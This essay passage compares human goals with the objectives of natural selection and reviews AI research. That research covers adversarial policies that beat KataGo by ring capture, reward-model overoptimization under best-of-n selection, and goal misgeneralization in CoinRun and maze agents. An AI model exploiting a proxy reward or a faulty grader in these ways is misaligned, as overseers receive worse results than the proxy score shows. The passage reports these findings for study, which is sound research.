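People can adopt a goal that has never brought them any reward. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) used abstract patterns that each person saw only once. When a pattern was the goal, getting it could take the place of a reward, so people learned which actions produced it. Getting it also set off reward-like activity in the brain's dopamine circuits. Both that paper and its 2022 published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, report evidence that prefrontal areas involved in deliberate control may shape this response.

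Such goals are harder to learn from. In the first of six experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), 54 people learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, the right key earned a point. In others, it produced whichever of two patterns the screen had just labelled as the goal. People learned better from points, with accuracy roughly 3 to 10 percentage points higher, even when the goal pattern stayed the same throughout a block. They did worse still as the number of goal patterns rose from one to four, although they recognized the goals just as reliably.

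A second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal images constant. In some blocks, a simple rule such as "all the filled shapes" identified them, while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The simple rule improved accuracy by about 3 to 13 percentage points. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning, and later store a shortened rule for recognizing success. The extra difficulty of learning from new goals could mean that the brain's reward learning evolved for more direct rewards. But people also have years of practice with points from games and school, which could explain much of the difference.

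A temporary goal can even outweigh ordinary reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick the best option in some sets and the worst in others. Most earlier studies had only asked for the best, so researchers couldn't tell whether brain activity reflected an option's reward or its fit to the task. In this study, fit to the task explained both choices and brain activity better than reward did, though a separate signal for expected reward remained.

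In Yudkowsky's account, goals come from the reward system, but in these experiments an instruction sets the goal and the reward system responds to it. People can clearly be given a new goal to plan toward, at least for an hour. But the experiments don't explain why people accept the instruction. They may want to please the experimenter or to feel competent, in which case they adopt the new goal because of older rewards.

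### Innate rewards or acquired goals

De Font-Reaulx describes the resulting dispute. Researchers want "reward" to mean both what people are ultimately trying to achieve and a signal simple enough for the brain to produce innately and learn from, but nothing obvious fits both descriptions.

On the innate view, reward consists of built-in signals for things like food, sex and injury. These signals suit the learning rule well because they are simple and stable. But the view also implies that science, love and the welfare of one's children matter only as ways to trigger those signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them.

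On the goal-based view, people are rewarded by achieving whatever they want for its own sake, even if that is a proof of a mathematical conjecture. This fits the experiments with patterns and how people explain their own actions. But if people learn such goals, something must already have guided that learning, and the view doesn't explain what. Proving a conjecture also seems to reward people in a very different way than a mouthful of sugar does.

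Byrnes's account of social rewards is one reply to the first problem with the innate view. He argues that human reward circuits respond to thoughts as well as to events. For example, a woman who realizes that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward at the moment she realizes it. He thinks people also reward themselves constantly by imagining how they would look to those they admire. A volunteer who gets the right pattern could feel a little pride in this way. Mathematicians could care about proofs for a similar reason, at least at first. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review from December 2025, also starts from innate rewards and adds learned associations and other people as sources of what a person finds rewarding.

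De Font-Reaulx's own view is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden "basic value". On this view, reasoning can directly change what a person wants. Someone who wants a donut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without tasting it again. Dickinson's rats apparently couldn't change how much they wanted a drink in this way. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning from the signals works only if they aren't systematically misleading. A mind whose basic value was healthy eating, and whose signal was sweetness, would never learn the right values from the signal alone. The view also doesn't make fitness the target, because basic value is defined by its role in guiding a mind and doesn't have to correspond to anything in the world.

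A devaluation test for acquired goals could decide between the innate and goal-based views. Experimenters would have volunteers pursue an arbitrary goal for weeks, until they could keep it in mind without effort. They would then remove the innate rewards that might support the goal by paying everyone in advance, making the results anonymous and ending all praise. The volunteers would need time under these conditions, because a planner may keep using an old value until it experiences the outcome again, as the full rats did with food. Finally, the experimenters would test whether the volunteers still worked for the goal without feedback, and whether reaching it still produced a reward-like signal in the brain.

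If acquired goals get their value from innate rewards, the work and the signal should fade. If the goals have become rewards in their own right, both should last as long as people keep the goals. Private pride would be hard to remove, so continued work would count only against versions of the innate view that leave pride out. The same experiment could test de Font-Reaulx's view by convincing some volunteers that the signal had misled them about what was worth having. On that view, they should stop working for the goal even if reaching it still sets off the signal.

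## What human behaviour shows about fitness, pleasure and chosen goals

Nobody has run that devaluation test, but fitness, pleasure, simple drives and learned values often conflict in people's ordinary choices. People also know about options that no rat could consider, such as contraception, sperm banks and heroin. Their choices about these options are strong evidence against fitness as their main target, and weaker evidence against pleasure.

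### Children people could have and don't

A woman who wanted above all to spread her gene variants might use contraception to space her children or give each one a better start. She wouldn't use it to stay childless unless she put the effort she saved into helping relatives. A child carries half her variants on average and a niece or nephew carries a quarter, so to make up for two children of her own she would have to help her siblings have and raise four extra children.

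Birth rates are falling even where parents could afford more children. According to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run without migration. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think global fertility has probably fallen below replacement this year, about two decades earlier than the UN expected. Their evidence includes 37 countries where births were 9.3% lower than the UN had projected (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

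Lack of money doesn't explain the decline. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia and spends billions on incentives for parents, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde suggests that modern life makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third. Someone who wanted descendants above everything else would still consider childlessness the worst option.

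Sperm donation is a cleaner test, because a donor can have many children without raising any of them. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre observes that few men are very interested in donating. Sperm banks reject most applicants, so the small number of donors makes interest look lower than it is. But men who wanted descendants above all would pay to donate, and in practice the banks usually pay donors. Egg donation takes weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, and few women volunteer in order to have more descendants.

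A small number of people may be pursuing something close to fitness. Some men go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, and a few fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm.

### Whether evolution succeeded anyway

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, draws the opposite conclusion from human history. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than an average great ape species, which he treats as a mild success. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out. They haven't, but that could also be because no other species ever became intelligent enough to build anything.

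TekhneMakre objected that natural selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a variant gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but lowers everyone's offspring by 20% once it has spread. Carriers always do better, so the variant takes over. If each individual originally left one successor, it now leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the population shrinks by 12% every generation. Cannell replied that groups with such variants die out, so selection between groups works against the variants. TekhneMakre thinks that kind of selection is far weaker than selection within a species.

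Even if population were the right measure of evolution's success, it would be a poor guide to motives. One commenter on Cannell's essay proposed measuring success by total body mass, and noted that only cattle beat humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, so their success is not evidence of what cows want. Similarly, people invented farming and medicine for many reasons, and would probably have become numerous whether they wanted descendants, comfort or power. To find out what a planner pursues, one has to look at what it does when its possible goals conflict, as they do at a fertility clinic. Population size measures only how much of the original objective the planner's choices happened to produce.

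Cannell also argues from people's motives, citing noble families who cared about their bloodlines and the old command to "be fruitful and multiply". In his view, an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had a word for it. This is a reasonable reply to arguments based only on people's ignorance of genetics, but it doesn't explain why people who do understand genetics so rarely donate sperm.

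Another reply to Cannell separates the claim that a planner need not desire what its training selected for from the claim that it cannot desire it. Most people are evidence for the first claim, and the most determined donors are evidence against the second. Neither group shows how likely a new planner is to desire the original objective, or how badly things would go if it didn't. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* similarly distinguishes the modest claim that people trade fitness against other values from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness.

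Some of the disagreement is about what "maximizer" means. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal whose title now marks it as out of date, counts someone who pursues fitness badly through proxies as a mediocre maximizer. On that definition, a squirrel with no concept of fitness could qualify, and pursuing proxies is no longer distinct from pursuing the objective.

Cannell rejects forecasts of human decline as evidence because they assume the failure they are supposed to prove. The current birth rate is an observation rather than a forecast, but it doesn't refute him either. The UN expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. At either peak, there would be far more people than there have ever been apes.

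Groups that have many children could also reverse the decline. Suppose 1% of people average four children each and the rest average 1.5. The ratio of the small group to the rest grows by a factor of 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 per generation, so the small group becomes the majority after five generations, or about 125 years. This assumes that nearly all its children stay and keep its habits. Recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption. Aris reports that birth rates are falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, whom forecasters had expected to keep the average up.

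### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever evolution's target. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all of the first kind breed, three quarters of the mixed kind and half of the dark kind. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or egg cells, the fitness of each variant is the number of copies it leaves per copy at the start:

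light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the two numbers measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that he was selecting for fitness and that this happened to favour pale moths. Sotala thinks the same is true in nature, where birds do the selecting. Selection favoured dark moths when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, and pale moths again once the air was cleaner. The idea has a precedent in the literature on evolution, where *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can measure the intensity of selection.

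Sotala therefore thinks people are still pursuing what selection favoured, a mixture of desires for sex, children, looking after children and much else. He rejects Yudkowsky's suggestion that contraception broke a link between sex and offspring. Sex alone never produced surviving children, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it, and parents limited their families long before modern contraception. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry their small children, tend to want fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. Small families may therefore be an old response to circumstances. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them.

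One commenter accepted most of these facts but rejected the comparison with a breeder. The breeder chooses a colour first, and the fitness numbers follow from that choice. In nature, the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and selection favours that colour while it helps. Selection still depends on survival and reproduction when the favoured colour changes, so they describe the target better than any colour does. Another commenter made the point differently, saying that selection for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat is also selection for the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short". Fitness would be a list of such rules too long for any genome to hold.

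The replies show that "fitness" describes a real pattern in what selection favours. Sotala is still right that selection never rewarded a brain for representing that pattern, only for particular traits that fitted it at the time. This undermines one argument from the comparison with AI, that evolution trained people on a single fixed goal and failed to instil it. An AI that engineers consistently reward for winning at Go receives a much more consistent training signal than human ancestors did.

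Much of the comparison still holds. Sotala accepts that behaviour can persist after it stops having its original effects, and that training an AI to pursue a goal in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will do so elsewhere. His account of human desires is also close to Yudkowsky's from 2007, in which planners inherit a collection of motives that selection favoured separately. They differ mainly on how far people have departed from their ancestors. The commenter who disputed the moth example argued that general motives can lead to completely new behaviour when circumstances change, as when curiosity, altruism and the fear of death led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood that project, just as modern readers understand the motives of the characters in *Gilgamesh*. An observer who recognized every human desire could still fail to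 predict the birth rate if the same desires now had different consequences.

### Drugs and the timing of reward

If people aimed at the reward signal, addictive drugs should appeal to nearly everyone who knew their effects. Yet most people who know about heroin never seek it out, and most patients given morphine after an operation stop when they no longer need it. This is good evidence that people don't plan for the strongest immediate reward signal. It is weaker evidence that they don't plan for the most reward over a lifetime, since addiction may reduce that total. People who have never tried a drug also have no experience of its reward, so they may not have learned to want it.

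The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains both addiction and abstinence by the timing of rewards. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), he argues that natural selection is too slow to set people's goals directly, so the goals they keep during their lives must depend on patterns of reward. Addictive and healthy choices use the same machinery, but an addictive one leads to a preference that is only temporary. Ainslie suggests two causes. Appetite may suddenly make a reward stronger when it is close, or people may discount delayed rewards along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. A standard formula for such a curve is

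V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. Suppose a man values a night of heavy drinking at 40 and running well in a race four days later at 100, with k = 1 per day. Ten days before the party, the drinking is worth 40/11 ≈ 3.6 to him and the race 100/15 ≈ 6.7, so he plans to stay sober. At the party, the drinking is worth 40 and the race only 100/5 = 20, so he drinks. His preference switches when the party is about 1.7 days away.

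Someone who knows he would lapse if he went somewhere may decide a week ahead not to go. His refusal would look like indifference to reward, but on Ainslie's account reward motivates both the plan and the lapse. Abstinence therefore can't show that reward plays no part in people's choices. Ainslie adds that if someone steadily preferred a drug, only its eventual harm to fitness would distinguish it from an ordinary goal. He makes a similar point about birth control, which can make people better off while leading them to have fewer children.

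### Giving up food, sex and safety

People can't be aiming only to satisfy simple drives either. Monks and nuns give up sex, hunger strikers refuse food, and some people risk their lives for strangers or for a political cause. Adoptive parents spend years raising children who share no more of their genetic variants than strangers do.

These cases aren't equally strong. Adoption fits an inherited desire to care for children, which never depended on the children being one's own. A monk may get companionship and respect in return for celibacy. A person who dies anonymously for a cause gets neither, but could still have acted from a wish for approval, since a desire can motivate someone without being satisfied. A defender could explain any sacrifice by proposing enough hidden drives, but the theory would then predict very little. It is simpler to suppose that people can acquire goals, such as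 a country's independence, that outweigh hunger and fear.

Acquired goals may still depend on reward. Ainslie argues that imagination can supply reward without any outside event, and that a proxy which makes a good story can become a goal in its own right. One of his examples is a collector who enjoys believing that Matisse painted the picture on his wall. The collector could seek more enjoyment by telling himself that every picture he owned was a Matisse, but the belief would soon stop being exciting.

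Ainslie compares this loss of value to inflation. A belief that people can adopt whenever they like loses its power to reward them, just as money loses value if anyone can print it. A belief keeps its value if something makes it stand out from the alternatives, such as a convincing argument, a rare coincidence or the word of an authority. The collector therefore has to care whether Matisse painted the picture. Reward sustains his goal, but his plans are about the painting, so he checks its history, consults experts and would rather hear bad news than a flattering lie.

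The same explanation would work for a scientist who wants a proof or a rebel who wants independence. It makes Turner's distinction between what reward strengthens and what a planner pursues easier to see in people. It is hard to test, because nobody can easily measure reward that occurs entirely in the imagination, but laboratory evidence that arbitrary goals can trigger reward-like signals makes the explanation more plausible.

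### Whether every desire aims at pleasure

The view that the collector secretly wants only the enjoyment is an example of *psychological hedonism*, the theory that people ultimately want only to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and want everything else as a means to that. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give someone any life they liked as a convincing illusion. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), don't think this refutes hedonism, because a hedonist can reply that the thought of plugging in is so unpleasant that people avoid it.

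They offer an argument from natural selection instead. Suppose selection favours parents who protect their children from danger. One kind of parent wants the child to be safe for its own sake. A hedonistic parent helps only because she expects to feel worse if she doesn't. Both have to notice the danger, but the hedonist also has to feel distress and conclude that helping is the best way to relieve it.

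In an invented example, each parent notices 90% of dangers. The parent who wants the child to be safe helps in 90% of cases. The hedonist's extra step works 95% of the time, so she helps in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Sober and Wilson add that wanting the child's safety should be no harder to evolve and should take no more resources to run, since the hedonist already needs the concept of a child in danger. A parent with both motives also has a backup when one fails. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection probably gave people some ultimate desires for the welfare of others alongside their desire for pleasure.

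The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that selection could have made a hedonist just as reliable by giving her a fixed belief that caring for her children will make her feel best. If no evidence can change the belief, she will help as often as the other parent. Yudkowsky similarly described the squirrel's built-in reward as a belief about calories that the squirrel can't revise.

Stich's reply shows that reliability alone can't rule out hedonism, but it defends hedonism by adding a belief that works exactly like a desire for the child's welfare. The two parents would differ only if someone changed the hedonist's belief, perhaps by offering her a pill that she knew would make her forget the danger and feel wonderful. Most parents would probably refuse the pill while their child was drowning, and a hedonist would have to say that they refuse because deciding to take it would hurt too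 much. Sober and Wilson's argument is therefore best read as a reason to doubt that selection would make every motive depend on pleasure. It supports the view that parents have an ultimate desire for their children to do well, which is still a proxy for fitness.

### One species, observed afterwards

Billions of people turn down chances to spread their genes, but they share nearly all of their genes and a single evolutionary history. They therefore count as roughly one independent case when estimating how often selection produces planners that want the original objective.

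A simple calculation shows how little one case can establish. Let q be the fraction of evolved planning species that come to pursue fitness, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After one species that doesn't pursue fitness, the probability that q is greater than some value x is

(1 − x)²

The average estimate of q falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but there is still a 5% chance that q exceeds 0.78. One case is enough to disprove the claim that selection always instils its objective, but not enough to support the claim that it almost never does.

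The human case is also hard to interpret because selection has had too little time to respond to people's knowledge of fitness. And because people describe the objective after seeing the result, they can choose a description that suits their argument. Human history so far fits selection for copies of DNA molecules and selection for copies of the information in them equally well. If people one day stored their genomes on computers and gave up their bodies, they would fail to copy the molecules but might succeed in copying the information.

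The choice of species matters too, because humans are an unusual product of natural selection. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which greatly outnumber or outweigh people, though they don't plan and so aren't evidence about a planner's goals. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues that human capabilities pulled so far ahead of evolution for reasons specific to evolution. The gap between human goals and genetic fitness could also have causes specific to evolution. Engineers can avoid some of these problems with artificial agents, because they can write down the reward before training and train many agents under different conditions.

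## What reinforcement learning agents and search over learned rewards show

Game-playing programs are a useful first case because engineers built them by attaching a planner to a learned evaluator, and the rules determine who has won. When the evaluator rates a lost position highly, researchers can see whether planning corrects the mistake or leads the program to play for that position.

### Search on top of a value network

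In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a free Go program that is far stronger than any professional when it searches. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy head suggests plausible next moves, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from a position.

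The search starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The value head rates that position, and the program averages the rating into its estimate for every move on the way there. Each such trip is a visit. In programs of this type, the search chooses which move to follow by maximizing roughly

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average rating of the positions examined after move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy head gives that move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried move a from there, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good ratings, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has rarely tried.

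In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator describes how the network and the search improve each other. Search plays better than the network alone, so KataGo uses search to play games against itself, then trains the network to predict the moves and winners of those games. Game results therefore keep correcting the value head's learned estimates, but only for the kinds of position that arise in self-play.

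More search helps if the value head's errors are random, because they average out, or if the search goes deep enough to reach the outcome on the board. It helps much less if the value head has the same error in every position the search reaches.

### An attack that survives search

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a mistake by training an adversary, a second program that learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value head usually gave it a better than 99% chance of winning, often until one move before the capture.

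| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Increasing the search about 2,400 times, to ten million visits, takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware and reduced the adversary's win rate by only about 25 percentage points. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo, and its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. One of the researchers learned the adversary's strategy from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

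So planning corrected some of the evaluator's errors, but slowly. Search catches a mistake more easily when its consequences appear within a few moves. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained another adversary that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, with disastrous results. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster at high visit counts than that of the ring attacks.

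KataGo has learned something more like a false belief about rings than a desire for them as a proxy for winning. Once its search sees the capture coming, its estimated chance of winning drops sharply, and it no longer treats the ring as an asset. The attacks show that a planner can act with great skill on a false belief about its objective until very late in the game.

### Attempts to repair the evaluator

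In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings.

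Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each one. KataGo's own repairs continued into 2024, but an adversary that built larger rings won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The researchers also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender coped with every earlier attacker, but the last attacker beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. This training did help somewhat, because another new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

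For the third defence, they changed the network's design. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might make a large ring hard to recognize. They instead trained a program with a transformer, in which each point can draw directly on every other. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, but after retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

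In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two designs and got a more encouraging result. From 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat their conventional network about 70% of the time and the mixed one about 24% of the time. However, they didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and in Tseng and colleagues' experiments retraining made the adversary much more successful.

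Wu thinks KataGo's network relies on rules of thumb. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, and players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of its corner points each side holds. The rule fails for some groups that loop back on themselves. Hand-made examples have corrected most of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved because fights involving these groups come in so many combinations. People tend to understand the exception after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

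This is some evidence against the view that varied training replaces proxies with the real objective. KataGo trained through self-play on millions of games, with an exact reward for winning and a strong opponent. It still kept the faulty rule, because the games in which the rule failed hardly ever occurred.

### Searching until the true reward falls

KataGo's search can reach positions that the rules of Go score directly. But when a language model's answers are scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, searching more doesn't check the answers against people's actual preferences.

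In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because human judgments are expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then had a language model generate n answers to each prompt and selected the one the proxy scored highest, a method called best-of-n. As n grew, the gold score of the selected answer first rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

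The curve they fitted to the gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gain in gold score over an answer chosen at random. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the model's answers from where they started, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

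d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

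| Answers searched (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, searching 60,000 answers gives a worse result than stopping at ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. An answer with proxy score x then has an average true score of

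x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real, so the true score still rises whenever the proxy score does. The true score can fall only if the proxy's errors behave differently, for instance by getting worse among the answers it scores highest.

Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger language model didn't over-optimize sooner. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers, the fitted curve became R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

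Best-of-n is built to select the output its evaluator scores highest, so the experiment can't show what goals a planner would develop. The argument that varied training corrects goals assumes that stronger optimization of a proxy eventually gives worse results, and the experiment supports this. But correction also requires a way to detect the worse results. In this experiment, only the researchers saw the gold score, and the proxy score didn't reveal the decline.

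### What later work has changed

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true reward.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

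√min(log M, K)

K equals d², so with plenty of data the gain rises in proportion to d, as it does at the start of Gao and colleagues' curve. Once K passes log M, more optimization adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks making things worse. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

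More data raises the achievable gain slowly because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Increasing M a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6 and the achievable gain by only about 25%.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for good outcomes will do catastrophically badly, while random behaviour is safe and an agent with the right limits on its ability does well. One condition is that the current world is far better than what an agent would produce by maximizing an arbitrary goal. This condition seems plausible for an extremely powerful agent but has little bearing on a program that picks among a hundred answers. The result also concerns a proxy that nobody revises, whereas KataGo's developers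 have been revising its evaluator for years.

### The coin and the end of the level

In all these systems, engineers chose what the search would maximize. Other experiments test what goal an agent learns when training rewards only its behaviour.

The best-known example is the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. When they moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels prevented this.

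This is goal misgeneralization, but a simple habit could make the agent run right. The agent doesn't need to predict what it will find at the end of the level, so the result is weak evidence about planners.

### Keys without chests

In a second game, Langosco and colleagues' agent moved through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests outnumbered keys. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agent kept collecting keys well beyond the number it could use.

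Suppose there are 3 keys and 10 chests. The most chests the agent can open is

min(keys collected, chests)

so every key is worth one chest, and picking up any key in sight is a good policy. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the first three keys are worth one chest each and the other seven are worth nothing. Fetching them only delays the reward.

The agent needs a key to open a chest, so keys help cause the reward, whereas the end of a CoinRun level only happened to be where the coin was. Value therefore spreads back from chests to keys during training, just as it spread from ice cream to the shop front. When the agent keeps collecting keys after they stop being useful, it is treating something it first valued as a means as an end. Of these simple agents' behaviors, this is the most similar to people who keep seeking sugar when they have plenty of food.

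The agent may hoard keys because it learned to pursue them for their own sake, or because it never learned that surplus keys open nothing, since no training level contained surplus keys. Experimenters faced the same ambiguity with rats that work for food they no longer need, but they could address it by letting the rats taste the food again. To establish the first explanation for the maze agent, researchers would have to show that its network predicts the extra keys will be useless and that the agent collects them anyway.

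### Looking for the levels where the proxy fails

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to give the rare, informative levels more weight. In a simple case, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always reaches that corner, wherever the cheese is, averages 0.999. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can therefore produce either this mouse or one that seeks the cheese.

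Its *regret* in a particular maze is the best reward available there minus the reward it gets:

regret = V(best) − V(mouse)

In the thousandth maze, the mouse's regret is 1. *Minimax regret* training uses an adversary to find mazes where the mouse's regret is high and trains the mouse on those, so it gets frequent practice on failures that would otherwise be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the mouse's worst regret within some small margin of the lowest possible, its average reward on any mix of the available mazes will be within the same margin of the best possible.

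They compared regret-based methods with ordinary training in three kinds of maze. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third used keys and chests. They varied how often the proxy and the objective conflicted during training, from one maze in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training produced the right behaviour only when they conflicted in about one in ten of the corner and key mazes, or about one in 100 of the dish mazes. The best regret-based method produced the right behaviour in all three kinds of maze at every rate they tried, even the lowest.

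These results are the best experimental support for the claim that varied training can move an agent's goal towards the original objective. They also suggest that searching for failures matters more than the amount of variety, which is consistent with KataGo still having exploitable weaknesses after millions of ordinary games.

The best method used the highest possible reward in every maze, which a separate program found by solving the maze first. Few engineers could supply that figure. When the adversary had to estimate it from the best score so far, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. An agent seldom scores well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimate was too low for those mazes, and the adversary gave them too little weight even though they were the ones that mattered. If none of the training mazes put the proxy in conflict with the original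 objective, the adversary could help only if it could create mazes that did.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume the reward is correct in the unusual cases. If a faulty grader rewards the wrong thing in those cases, finding them would teach the agent the grader's mistake.

### A planner nobody built

The maze experiments don't establish whether their agents plan at all. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) examined the network of an agent that apparently does. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned only from rewards for good results. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but its network can run several rounds of computation before each move.

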